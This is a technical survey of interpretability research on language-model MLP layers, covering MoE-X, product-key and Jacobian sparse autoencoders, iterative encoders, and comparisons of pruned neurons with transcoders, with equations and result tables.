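Schug studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug analyzed the whole set of neurons active on a token, called a feedforward circuit and identified by its gate values. There are astronomically many possible circuits, as with ReLU regions, so Schug compared each one with its nearest neighbors in a database of gate values from other stories. The circuit for "dog" resembled circuits for other animals, and the one for "Max" resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the nearest neighbors were fairly distant and had no apparent connection. This method identifies a circuit's context but not what any single neuron does.

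To test whether the gates affect the model's answers, Schug collected pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the stories, such as "turtle" and "slow", and gave the model prompts like "The turtle was". While the model processed one prompt, Schug replaced its gate values with those from a prompt about a different noun. The neurons' readings still came from the model's own activations, so the intervention changed which maps were applied and how strongly.

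The outcome measure was m, the model's score for the original adjective minus its score for the other noun's adjective. The normalized indirect effect is

NIE = ( m_patched − m_original ) / ( m_other − m_original )

The effect is 0 if the patch doesn't change m and 1 if it changes m as much as changing the whole prompt does. If m is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the other prompt and 1 after patching, the effect is 3/8, or about 0.38.

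Schug found only moderate effects. Patching at the noun had more effect than patching at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the associated fact as soon as it reads the noun. Patching the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but patching all four together had a much larger effect. Schug suggests that the embeddings may also store some of these simple associations.

The gates are therefore part of the cause, and frozen edges would omit them. Patching the readings while holding the gates fixed would show how much of the fact depends on each, but Schug does not report that experiment.

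### MoE-X and the wide sparse MLP

Ordinary mixtures of experts can also be read as collections of neurons. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture with expert weights ω_j equals one wide MLP:

Σ_j ω_j W_dec^(j) z^(j) = W_dec z, where z = (ω₁z^(1), …, ω_M z^(M))

The block z^(j) of z contains the hidden activations of expert j, and is all zeros if the layer doesn't select that expert. W_dec consists of all the experts' decoders placed side by side.

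MoE-X makes the selected blocks sparse too. It uses ReLU inside the experts and sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert, the router estimates this number from the mean and variance of each expert's encoder weights. Like sgatlin, MoE-X is part of the language model and does not imitate an existing MLP.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on models trained to predict chess moves, where the board provides a known set of concepts. Coverage measures how well the best single unit detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the units recover the whole board. All models in the table use the same number of active parameters.

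| Layer | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense MLP, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense MLP, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Standard mixture | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The mixture structure accounts for most of the gain in coverage, and ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction. On average, about 166 hidden units were active with ReLU, compared with about 4,091 with GELU. The special router adds little. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 on one benchmark of ordinary text, compared with 18.4 for a standard mixture and 22.8 for GPT-2 small, which uses fewer active parameters.

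MoE-X mainly reduces the compute required for a wide layer. The expert weight multiplies each neuron's activation, but all the neurons in an expert share it. With those weights held fixed, MoE-X is an ordinary ReLU layer, and the rank of its Jacobian can't exceed the number of active neurons.

Later work supports the idea that expert neurons are easier to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixtures respond to fewer unrelated concepts than those in dense MLPs. The benefit may not extend to the layer's output, though. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) scored how specifically a written description fit each output coordinate. A standard mixture scored 0.268, below a dense model's 0.375. The paper's own design, in which each of 768 small experts writes to a single coordinate, scored 0.523. Its language-modeling loss was 2.417, slightly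 better than the dense model's 2.452 but much worse than the standard mixture's 2.22. Each expert contains eight gated neurons, so it can detect more complicated patterns than a linear neuron. But only 38 experts are active on a token, which limits the Jacobian's rank to 38.

### Product-key transcoders

Yang and colleagues suspect that PEER scores poorly on chess because its product keys, the paired lists that sgatlin also uses, prevent experts from being selected independently. They did not test this separately, and PEER differs from MoE-X in other ways. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose at EleutherAI found some evidence in the other direction, using layers that do imitate existing MLPs.

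They used product keys to build the encoder of a skip transcoder. Feature (i, j) has the pre-activation

p_i · x + q_j · x = (p_i + q_j) · x

so 100 vectors p_i and 100 vectors q_j provide encoders for 10,000 features. Each feature keeps its own decoder. An ordinary transcoder could use the same 10,000 sums as its encoders, but it could also use any others. Product keys therefore make width cheaper and reduce what a layer of a given width can express. They recover no products of inputs, despite the name, because the two readings are added.

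The researchers compared the two designs on three layers of SmolLM 2 135M, a small language model. Product-key transcoders could have up to four times as many features as ordinary ones and still train faster. At some sizes, they reached a similar FVU in less time. But the largest product-key transcoders took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that reached a lower FVU, partly because they needed smaller batches to fit in memory. All the runs used only 0.3 billion tokens, and the trends suggested that the product-key versions would not catch up with more training.

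Features learned with product keys scored slightly higher on the detection and fuzzing tests. Features that shared part of an encoder also had more similar decoders and written explanations, so an analyst can group features by the part they share. Some of this similarity is expected, because features that share half an encoder tend to respond to similar inputs. The gains in FVU and training time were not consistent across layers, and the researchers were unsure whether product keys were worth using over an ordinary skip transcoder.

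## Two-stage sparse replacements and encoders with several steps

Product keys save computation by making an encoder less expressive. Other researchers have done the opposite by adding a second stage. One approach is to put sparse features on both sides of an MLP and study the map between them. The other is to keep a single layer of features but compute their activations in several steps.

### Features before and after an MLP

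In an early, informal experiment on Pythia 70M, researchers trained one SAE on the residual stream before an MLP and another on the MLP's output. They then trained simple maps to predict the second set of features from the first. A small MLP did better than a linear map on average, but only because of a minority of features. By an arbitrary cutoff, the linear map was almost as accurate for 78% of the features in one early layer and for 96% to 99% in four later ones. Many of the features the linear map predicted worst had very large activations and fired on the first tokens of a text or its first period or line break. Making the small MLP's hidden units sparse did not make them much easier to interpret.

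These maps reflect correlations in the data, so they could predict a feature well without following the MLP's own computation. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by leaving the real MLP between the two SAEs. Their composed function is

f(s) = encode_out( MLP( decode_in( TopK(s) ) ) )

The function takes the activations s of the first SAE's features, decodes them into a vector, runs the MLP on that vector, and encodes the output as activations of the second SAE's features. This is the original MLP written in terms of features, so it contains all of the MLP's nonlinearities. The errors come from the two SAEs, because the MLP receives a reconstruction of its input and the second SAE captures only part of its output.

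For the map to be readable, each output feature should depend on only a few input features. Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage this, because it fits each SAE separately.

### A penalty on the connections

Farnik and colleagues train both SAEs together and penalize the Jacobian of f:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ_ij |J_ij|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, x̂ and ŷ are their SAE reconstructions, and J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. The penalty pushes most of these derivatives toward zero, whereas Jacobian matching trains a replacement layer to have derivatives close to the original MLP's.

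Computing the penalty takes at most k² entries of J per token, because only k features are active on each side. The TopK step inside f sets the derivative with respect to every inactive input feature to zero, and inactive output features don't respond to small changes. For k = 32, that is at most 1,024 entries per token. With 32,000 features on each side, the full J has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens.

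For an MLP without gates, the remaining entries have a simple formula:

J_ij = e_i · W₂ diag(φ′) W₁ d_j

Here d_j is the decoder of the input feature, e_i is the encoder of the output feature, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two matrices, and φ′ contains the slope of each neuron at the current input. Computing the whole block takes three matrix multiplications. On Pythia 70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

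Farnik and colleagues tested only MLPs of this older type, but they expected the method to extend easily to GLUs. The derivative of a GLU, which Shabalin and Piotrowski use in their own Jacobian comparisons, has two terms:

W_down [ diag(σ(g)) W_up + diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate ]

The first term covers changes in the up readings u, and the second covers changes in the gate readings g. The calculation would therefore need one more term of the same kind.

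### Sparser connections in Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. At a moderate λ, reconstruction and the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. At larger values of λ, accuracy fell, almost entirely in the output SAE. The entries never reach exactly zero, so an analyst who wants a sparse graph still has to choose a cutoff.

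They repeated the training on models with randomized weights. Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models, and the penalty also helped more in those models. This control is useful because they note that earlier work found similar interpretability scores for ordinary SAEs on trained and random models. The sparse connections seem to reflect something the model learned.

A small derivative shows only that a small change has little effect. To check larger changes, Farnik and colleagues lowered one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the change in an output feature with the Jacobian entry. The two had nearly the same size in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Most curves relating one input feature to one output feature were straight lines, and many of the others were flat up to a threshold and straight after it. Straight lines were more common than with ordinary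 SAEs, so the penalty seems to select features for which the MLP is closer to linear.

The 97.7% is less informative than it looks. Training pushes most Jacobian entries toward zero, so in many of the matching pairs the input feature probably has almost no effect on the output feature. The test also changes one feature at a time, so it can't detect products. Suppose an output feature equals pq. If q stays at 3, lowering p by 1 lowers the output by exactly 3, as the Jacobian predicts. The prediction is also exact when q changes and p stays fixed. But if q is 0.5 on another prompt, the connection from p has a weight of 0.5 instead of 3. So the map can look linear for every pair of features even though its connection weights change from prompt to prompt. This matters most for GLUs, which compute products directly.

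### Testing the connections by removing them

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sparser connections were enough to run a model. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, kept only the strongest ones, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They repeated this for different numbers of connections and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. A lower score means fewer connections are enough to preserve the model's behavior.

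Fillingham and colleagues used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Across all four MLPs, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They scored 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer, their score was about seven times as high, although both scores were tiny and the researchers suspect poor tuning. The gain is modest compared with the drop in large Jacobian entries that Farnik and colleagues found. Part of the difference may arise because the score also penalizes poor reconstruction.

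Normalization is another obstacle. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each MLP, using a number that depends on every coordinate, so the Jacobian of the combined step takes too much computation. Fillingham and colleagues had to replace the normalization in their model with a function that acts on each coordinate separately.

They also proposed an alternative, staircase SAEs. Each layer's SAE has all the features of the earlier layers' SAEs plus some new ones, so a concept that passes through a layer unchanged can keep the same feature. Staircase SAEs improved the score by 19% across an MLP and its residual connection, but made it 29% worse across a whole transformer layer, including attention.

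Fillingham and colleagues give more weight to a relative score, which divides the raw score by the number of possible connections. It favors staircase SAEs by about 60% in both settings. But sharing features adds many possible connections, and in the last layer the staircase pair has 20 times as many as the ordinary pair. Its raw score there is 126% worse, but after dividing by 20, its relative score is 89% better. The raw score is closer to what an analyst needs, since it depends on how many connections there are to examine.

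### Connections that are the same on every prompt

In a Jacobian SAE, the strong connections can differ from token to token. A stricter design trains cross-layer transcoders in which each feature can take input from only a fixed set of earlier features. The direct weight from feature s to feature t is e_t · d_s, as in an attribution graph. Training determines which of these weights to keep and which to set to zero on every input. Attention patterns and normalization still come from the original model.

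This design doesn't need a linear approximation, because each transcoder still has a single threshold and the weights are fixed, but it is less accurate. In an early trial on Pythia 70M, the error fell as features gained more connections but stayed high, and many features never fired. Each layer also received only the outputs of earlier features, with no error terms to correct them, so errors built up even when no connections were removed.

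Many of the features and connections looked interpretable, but in the run examined most closely, the median feature had about 100 connections, far too many to check by hand. Feature splitting made this worse. If a later feature depends on whether the text mentions an animal, but the transcoder has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection to each of them instead of one connection to a general animal feature. Penalizing connections doesn't solve this if activation sparsity favors the narrow features. Memory is also a problem, because two layers with 262,000 features each have about 69 billion possible connections.

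### Why one step can miss the best code

The other approach keeps one set of features but improves the encoder. Given a dictionary D whose columns are the decoder directions, the best sparse code for an input x is the z that minimizes

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Classical sparse coding solves this problem from scratch for every input. An SAE's encoder instead learns to approximate the solution in one step, with one matrix and one threshold. The amortization gap is how much worse this approximation is than the solution from sparse coding.

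O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap can't be zero under standard conditions. They assume that at most K of N features are active, with K at least 2, and that the model compresses the features into M dimensions, which is fewer than N but enough for a slower method to recover the sparse code. A one-step encoder computes N pre-activations from only M numbers, so the pre-activations span at most M dimensions, and applying a function to each one separately can't recover every sparse code.

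A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose three features share a plane, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0.6, −0.8)

An encoder for feature 1 should respond to d₁ but not to d₂ or d₃ alone. If it reads along (a, b), ignoring d₂ and d₃ requires 0.6a + 0.8b ≤ 0 and 0.6a − 0.8b ≤ 0. Adding these gives a ≤ 0, but responding to d₁ requires a > 0. A threshold helps only if the activations are small. If the encoder reads along d₁, feature 2 with an activation of 2 gives a reading of 1.2, while feature 1 with an activation of 1 gives only 1.

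Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about the probability that a feature is present in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. If the feature's direction partly overlaps another feature's, no function of a single linear reading gives the right probability on every input. The proof doesn't cover TopK encoders, because whether a feature fires in them also depends on all the other readings.

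The gap could matter at the scale of language models. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026) estimate that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear one needs about 20,000. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, which falls between the two estimates.

### Computing a code in several steps

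In matching pursuit, as *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* describes it, the encoder picks the feature whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. In the example above, suppose the input is 2d₂. The readings along the three directions are 1.2, 2 and −0.56, so the encoder picks feature 2 and subtracts 2d₂. Nothing is left, so feature 1 never becomes active. A TopK encoder with k = 2 would have activated both features 1 and 2.

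An encoder can also revise all its activations together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use the rule

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK( S z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b) )

starting from zero and taking five steps. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, and b is a learned bias. The first step is an ordinary one-step encoder. After that, the matrix S lets each active feature raise or lower the others. With S = I − WD, a feature loses whatever part of its reading the other active features already account for. If W contains the three directions above, the first step for 2d₂ gives feature 1 a false activation of 1.2, and the second subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from it. The false activation also lowers feature 2 from 2 to 1.28 in the second step, which is one reason more steps are necessary.

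Nelson and colleagues learn S as a separate matrix. This is practical with their 4,096 features, but S would need about 69 billion entries for a dictionary of 262,000. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) instead ties the update matrices to the decoder, so each step follows the same reconstruction objective as the SAE.

### Lower error, less stable features

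Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps by training otherwise identical SAEs with one-step and five-step encoders. They used artificial data with known features as well as activations from Pythia 160M and from DINOv2, an image model. They also trained each SAE several times and measured how much the sets of active features overlapped between runs.

| Data | Error, one step | Error, five steps | Overlap between runs, one step | Overlap between runs, five steps |
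|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.319 | 0.040 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | 0.237 | 0.191 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the extra encoder steps nearly solved the problem. On real activations, they reduced the error by about a fifth but made the features less consistent from run to run. Nelson and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the training process, since the more expressive encoder should be able to find the stable solution. The inconsistency is a serious drawback for circuit tracing, and bilinear autoencoders have it too.

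The extra steps also made little difference to how well the features detect known concepts. On Pythia 160M, probing accuracy was 0.907 with one step, 0.908 with five, and 0.909 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

O'Neill and colleagues got more encouraging results with an encoder that had an ordinary hidden layer. On one layer of GPT-2 small, its normalized error was 0.055 with 31 active features, compared with 0.061 and 36 for a standard SAE. A language model given explanations of its features could also predict much more accurately when they fired, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the SAE. But those explanations were based only on each feature's strongest activations, and 22% of the encoder's features never fired, twice the SAE's share. Sparse coding with 100 steps per batch had a higher error than either, at 0.070, but used only about 19 active features after very small values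 were removed. Its features were about as interpretable as the SAE's, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned the method well.

### The encoder or the dictionary

A better encoder helps only if the dictionary contains the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using combinations of features that were left out of the training set. A step-by-step solver recovered the features almost perfectly when it was given the true dictionary. It did hardly better than an SAE's own encoder when it used the SAE's learned dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

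They then learned the dictionary with the solver as well. This worked with up to a few hundred features, but at 5,000 the learned directions were poor too. On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on the resulting codes averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The 0.2-point advantage over the raw activations is very small, and these tasks did not test new combinations of concepts.

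*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to the encoder instead. Its decoders are mostly zeros, which saves parameters. With trained encoders, these SAEs preserved the predictions of two larger language models less well than ordinary SAEs of equal size. Replacing the trained encoder with a form of matching pursuit, while keeping the dictionary fixed, closed most of the gap. The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. A solver can reconstruct activations well by choosing good combinations of dictionary directions, even when those directions are wrong.

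Vafaii and colleagues changed both parts. Their method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder and uses a learning rule designed to help with rare features. On Gemma 2 2B with 524,000 features, a single-feature classifier reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best one-step SAE trained on the same amount of data. On a test of changing one attribute of a concept without affecting the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 against 0.748. Another iterative method in the same comparison scored 75.1% and 0.685, worse than the one-step SAEs, so the extra steps alone can't explain BeFOND's advantage.

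### What would carry over to an MLP replacement

All this evidence comes from autoencoders, not from transcoders, which imitate an MLP. A low amortization gap is not the right goal for a transcoder, because it needs only what determines the MLP's output, while an autoencoder has to identify everything in x. The MLP's own neurons also apply just one nonlinear step to linear readings of x, so they may not be able to use a feature that takes five steps to find. Shi and colleagues mention this objection to iterative solvers. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-step encoder is too restrictive because the activations are the product of many layers of computation. That argument supports using multi-step encoders to describe the residual stream more than using them to replace a single MLP.

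A transcoder with a two-step encoder would still gain something. It could escape the parallelogram constraint, because a feature would no longer depend on a single linear reading. If s is the sum of two digits, then three hidden ReLUs are enough to compute

ReLU(s − 4) − 2 ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6)

which is 1 when s is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. But a two-step encoder built from thresholds is still piecewise linear, so it can only approximate products. The rank limit would also remain.

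### Edges through the second stage

Both approaches make influence harder to compute because a signal passes through a nonlinearity before it reaches the next feature's threshold. With Jacobian SAEs, that nonlinearity is the MLP. The edges take little compute, with only 1,024 per token at k = 32, but their weights depend on the slopes of the neurons and so change from prompt to prompt, as do the weights of edges through an MxD's hidden units.

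An analyst can freeze the slopes, but the edges then describe only inputs close to the current one and need not add up to the output feature's activation. Fillingham and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the derivatives as the input features go from a baseline to their actual values. The contributions then add up to the total change in the output feature's activation, but computing them takes many derivative calculations instead of one. If the map were close to linear across prompts, neither frozen slopes nor integrated gradients would be necessary. The tests by Farnik and colleagues don't establish that it is, because each test changed one feature at a time on a given input.

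With an iterative encoder, the analyst has to freeze the set of active features at every step. For two steps, and leaving out the bias, this gives

z = P₂ (I + S P₁) W x

where P₁ and P₂ set the features not selected at each step to zero. The result is exactly linear in x and easy to compute, because only k features are active at each step. But the direction that a feature reads from now depends on which other features are active.

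This can reverse the sign of an edge. In the three-feature example, when features 1 and 2 are active, a converged encoder reads feature 1 along (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to d₂. When features 1 and 3 are active, it reads feature 1 along (1, 0.75), which is orthogonal to d₃. An earlier feature that writes (0, 2) to the plane therefore has an edge of −1.5 to feature 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, with the same weights. A one-step encoder reading along d₁ would give an edge of zero in both cases.

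## The model's own neurons, made sparse

The designs so far all train new units. An option that takes much less compute is to use only the most active of the MLP's own neurons on each token. A replacement layer has to do better than this to be worth training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared such pruned MLPs with transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that neither was better on every measure.

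### Two features from each neuron

A GLU neuron's activation, σ(g)·u, can be positive or negative, so the neuron can write in either of two opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, which turns the 10,240 neurons in one of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs into 20,480 features.

Each of these features has roughly one reading direction, because strongly active neurons respond mainly along the sum or the difference of their two reading directions, w_up and w_gate. A neuron's effective encoders are w_up + w_gate for positive activations and w_up − w_gate for negative ones. Its decoders are its output direction and the reverse of that direction.

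The approximation works best when the two readings, g and u, are similar in size. At g = 6 and u = 1, the neuron's gradient is approximately w_gate + 6w_up. If w_gate and w_up are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient's cosine similarity with w_up + w_gate is only 0.81.

### Pruning with a learned correction

To prune an MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the k neurons with the largest absolute activations, with k between 32 and 128, and set the others to zero. If neuron i has activation a_i and output direction d_i, the pruned output is

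y = Σ_{i in top k} a_i d_i

On Gemma 3 4B, this is a poor replacement. Its FVU is above 1, so a layer that always returned the MLP's average output would have a lower error. They therefore train one matrix and one constant vector to correct the output:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

Because the correction is linear, it is equivalent to replacing every d_i with W_recon d_i. This changes the neurons' output directions but not their activations. W_recon is the same size as a skip matrix, so it has far fewer weights than a transcoder.

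With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU across models. Shabalin and Piotrowski then tried adding a skip path from the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, and a rank-one term for each neuron, gated by the neuron's activation, much like a rank-one MOLT transform. The skip path lowered the FVU, and the rank-one terms lowered it slightly further or made no difference, but neither addition lowered the KL divergence. In the main text, they write that the additions close some of the FVU gap. In the appendix, which covers more models, they place the transcoders between the versions with and without the skip path, which would mean the skip path closes the whole gap.

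The KL divergence comparison is not entirely fair, because the correction is trained on KL divergence as well as FVU, while the transcoders are trained on reconstruction error. Extra training on predictions also lowered the KL divergence of the skip transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues tested. Training the same kind of correction on a transcoder's output would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

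### Lower error without better predictions

A replacement layer can have a low FVU and a high KL divergence, or the reverse, because the model's predictions depend on some directions in the MLP's output much more than on others. Suppose 90% of the output's variance lies along a direction that later layers don't use, and 10% lies along a direction that determines the next word. A layer that reproduces only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but loses the information that determines the next word, while a layer that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

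Shabalin and Piotrowski found a milder version of this among transcoders trained on reconstruction error. They trained four types on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with 32 active features. The first is an ordinary transcoder. In the second, each encoder starts as a neuron's effective encoder instead of a random direction. In the third, each neuron has 16 features that can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. The fourth adds a penalty that pulls each feature toward a combination of four neurons.

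| Transcoder | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Encoders start at neurons | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Features tied to neurons | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Penalty toward neuron combinations | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

Starting the encoders at neurons, or tying features to them, raised the FVU but lowered the KL divergence by about 10%. The penalty made both worse, so being closer to the neurons is not enough to improve predictions.

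These results weaken the case for any design whose main advantage is a lower reconstruction error. This applies most to MOLTs, because Lindsey and colleagues compared them with transcoders on reconstruction error and Jacobian alignment but not on the model's predictions. It applies less to MxDs, which also had a lower next-token loss than transcoders. Adding a skip path to a transcoder improved predictions on Pythia 160M, but adding one to the corrected neurons did not help, perhaps because W_recon had already made the corrections that matter for predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neither MOLTs nor MxDs, so we don't know whether either would beat corrected neurons.

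### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 9% of one transcoder's features meet the 0.6 threshold, but they account for 64% of its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37% and 83%. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers.

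The neuron features also account for nearly all of a transcoder's Jacobian alignment. In the late layer of Gemma 3 4B where the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone matched that score, while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

The rank limit caps how high the score could be. If the MLP's Jacobian has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the best alignment that any matrix of rank r can reach is

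√( Σ_{i ≤ r} s_i² / Σ_i s_i² )

For singular values of 6, 3 and 2, this ceiling is 0.86 at rank 1 and 0.96 at rank 2. In late layers, pruned neurons already reach most of their ceiling, so a replacement layer with the same number of rank-one units could improve on them only slightly. A MOLT with the same number of active transforms has a higher active rank, so its ceiling is higher.

However, this measure favors neurons because the pruned MLP's Jacobian consists of terms taken directly from the full MLP's. Olah argues that a good replacement layer should leave out some of that Jacobian. The remaining features' low score is evidence against them, but it doesn't prove they are wrong.

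### Repeating the training

If a feature reflects something real in the MLP, a second transcoder should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in random seed, each with 64 active features. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder.

| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Neuron features | Shared neuron features |
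|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65k | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Neuron features make up 78% of the shared features in the narrowest transcoders and 48% in the widest. The widest transcoders are 32 times wider but have only slightly more than twice as many shared features. Many non-neuron features stay near their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the median cosine similarity between a non-neuron feature's encoder and its starting direction was 0.48, compared with about zero for neuron features.

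JumpReLU transcoders, the type in Gemma Scope 2, gave a different result. Those with 262,000 features had about 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 80% of the shared features were not copies of individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features. The conclusion that stable features are mostly neuron copies may therefore depend on how the transcoder learns.

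The addition experiment in Llama 3.1 8B is also less clear than its headline result suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed 87 features that write mainly to the part of the MLP's output that carries the sum, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. That is nearly as large a drop as from removing the 28 addition neurons, which lowered accuracy to 23.6%. Of the 87 features, 63 closely match neurons, and removing those alone lowered accuracy only to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and they consider these features artifacts of incomplete training. But removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points, so each group may compensate when the other is removed.

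### A language model with known units

Nobody knows the correct units of an ordinary language model, so when features and neurons don't match, either could be wrong. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model, whose MLPs have the same form as a transcoder, on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and only eight can be active on a token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether the neuron fired on new text with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

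They then trained a transcoder on one of these MLPs, giving it the correct number of features and of active features. Its normalized error was only 0.01, but the true output directions had an average cosine similarity of just 0.709 with the closest learned ones. The transcoder therefore recovered the units only partially, though the average doesn't show whether it got every unit slightly wrong or found some and missed others. An SAE trained on the MLP's output did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

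Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result by training GLU layers to copy one of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs. A copy of the same width had an FVU of 0.023 and reproduced 73% of the original neurons. A copy one-eighth as wide reproduced fewer than 1% of them but still explained about 85% of the MLP's variance (FVU 0.152).

Korznikov and colleagues compressed their sparse MLP, whose units were known, into an ordinary dense one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. If the neurons of large language models are similar mixtures, pruning selects units the model really computes with, but those units don't match the concepts a person would want to label.

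### Where transcoders do better

Individual neurons seem to predict many concepts well. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained classifiers on single neurons and single transcoder features for 113 tasks, such as recognizing sentiment or programming code. On average, neurons did better than transcoder features in all nine combinations of model and transcoder. For Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored 0.877 and transcoder features scored 0.849, where 0.5 is chance.

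Transcoders were better than the model's neurons at detecting specific pairs of words, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers picked the best unit and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for none with the model's neurons, even though the neurons' average classification score was 0.988. A unit can therefore separate the test examples almost perfectly without representing the concept. Transcoders on Qwen 3 4B were less specific, with the text containing the pair in 2.6% of cases for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one with a modified training objective.

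Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features when we look beyond their strongest activations. In another test, a language model received ten passages for each of two units and had to match a further passage to the right unit. It did about equally well on neurons and transcoder features when the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when they came from the full range of activations.

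A transcoder can combine several ambiguous neurons into a clearer unit. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons fired in one layer. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". A combination of four neurons matched the decoder of one of these features with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

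### Output meanings and the number of neurons needed

One response to such ambiguity is to label neurons by what they output instead of what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

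These results are consistent with the finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because they concern what a neuron adds each time it fires. An analyst tracing a circuit needs to know both which inputs activate a neuron and what it then adds. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

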